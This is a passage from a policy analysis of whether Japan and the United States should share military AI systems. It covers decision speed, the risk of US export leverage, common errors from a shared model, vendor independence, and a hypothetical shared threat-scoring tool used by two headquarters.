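The military case for sharing is mainly about speed. After analyzing the US-Israeli conflict with Iran, the Defense Ministry concluded in September that the SDF must not fall behind the pace of American decisions (Jiji Press, *Japan Defense Ministry Stresses Importance of AI Use*). If an American headquarters can settle on a plan in ten minutes and its Japanese counterpart needs two hours, the Americans must either wait or act alone.

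There is also a political case. In *Sustained Denial and Strategic Depth*, the Institute of Geoeconomics, a Tokyo think tank, starts from doubts about whether the United States would come to Japan's aid. It proposes that Japan's first response to an attack should lead smoothly into American involvement. To make that possible, it recommends real-time sharing of surveillance, standard data links and a common operational picture, which is a constantly updated map shared by both headquarters. The same doubts lead it to recommend more autonomous Japanese forces. Ayumi Teraoka, a political scientist at Brandeis University, sees no contradiction in pursuing both. At an April panel reported in the Jackson School's *Japan, AI, and emerging technologies* (2026), she described Japan as adapting the alliance to new demands, not leaving it.

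The June suspension gave critics of dependence a real example of an American order interrupting the Japanese government's work. It is weaker evidence of what would happen in a war, because the interruption affected software scanning and Washington would have strong reasons not to cut off an ally during a joint operation. But the two governments could disagree before fighting starts, for example about how to respond to a blockade, and control over Japan's access to AI would then give Washington leverage.

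Allies that use the same AI system are also exposed to the same errors. At the same panel, Ted Fujimoto, a researcher at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, presented work on the unpredictable and often incorrect output of large language models and argued against using AI in tactical decisions. If both headquarters use one model and it mistakes a fishing fleet for an invasion force, each will confirm the other's error, whereas two different models would at least sometimes give different answers.

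Avoiding dependence on a single vendor, as the Vision proposes, works well if a company goes bankrupt or doubles its prices. It helps much less against an export directive, because three American vendors are all subject to the same government. To prepare for a directive, the ministry needs at least one adequate system that it can run without American permission, such as a Japanese model or one already installed on its own computers. Such a system may well be less capable and, like an emergency stockpile, will cost money in years when nobody needs it.

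Allies can share data formats and a common map without sharing the model that interprets them. In May, participants at the symposium described in International House of Japan's *RAIS Inaugural Symposium "AI and Future Warfare" Event Report* (2026) discussed a related arrangement, in which Japan would keep control of its data and still use allied and global cloud services. They saw this as a design problem for the alliance as well as for Japan. The ministry seems to favor a similar approach, since the Vision calls for using allied governments' data standards. The drawback is that the two countries' models will sometimes produce different advice about the same ships, and someone will have little time to work out why.

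### One command tool in two headquarters

Heng's four kinds of interoperability help to show what could go wrong if a Japanese and an American headquarters shared a tool, though he does not apply them to this example himself. The hypothetical tool combines radar tracks and satellite images, scores each group of ships from 0 to 100 for how threatening it looks, and drafts options for the commander. Maven is a real system of broadly this kind, but its appearance in an outline does not mean that the SDF uses it.

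The first technical problem is data. If the tool can read every American track but only some of the Japanese ones, because the three services store them differently, the common map is incomplete. Updates are another problem. If the Americans install a new version on Monday and the Japanese, who have to test it first under the Vision, install it on Thursday, the same ship may have two different scores for three days.

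American and Japanese procedures can differ even when the scores agree. For example, the American rule might be to send a patrol aircraft at a score of 60, while the Japanese rule might be to wait for a second sensor if the score is below 80. If a group of ships scored 70, the American staff would send an aircraft and the Japanese staff would wait, though both would be following their instructions correctly.

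The postwar constitution and a policy of exclusive defense limit what the SDF may do, so a Japanese radar track might help the Americans carry out a strike that Japan could not lawfully carry out itself. The two governments would have to agree beforehand which data Japan passes on and for what purposes. Japan would also need to decide who reviews the tool, because the 2025 guideline does not seem to cover finished systems bought abroad.

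An American officer who has used the tool for years may know that it exaggerates the threat from fishing fleets at dawn, and may ignore a threat score of 70 without explaining why. A Japanese officer who is new to the tool could mistake this for recklessness. Repeated exercises are a good way to pass on such knowledge, but a major update can make some of it wrong, so the two staffs would have to train together again after each such update. In some of those exercises, the organizers should cut off the tool halfway through without warning and see whether the two headquarters can still agree on where the ships are.
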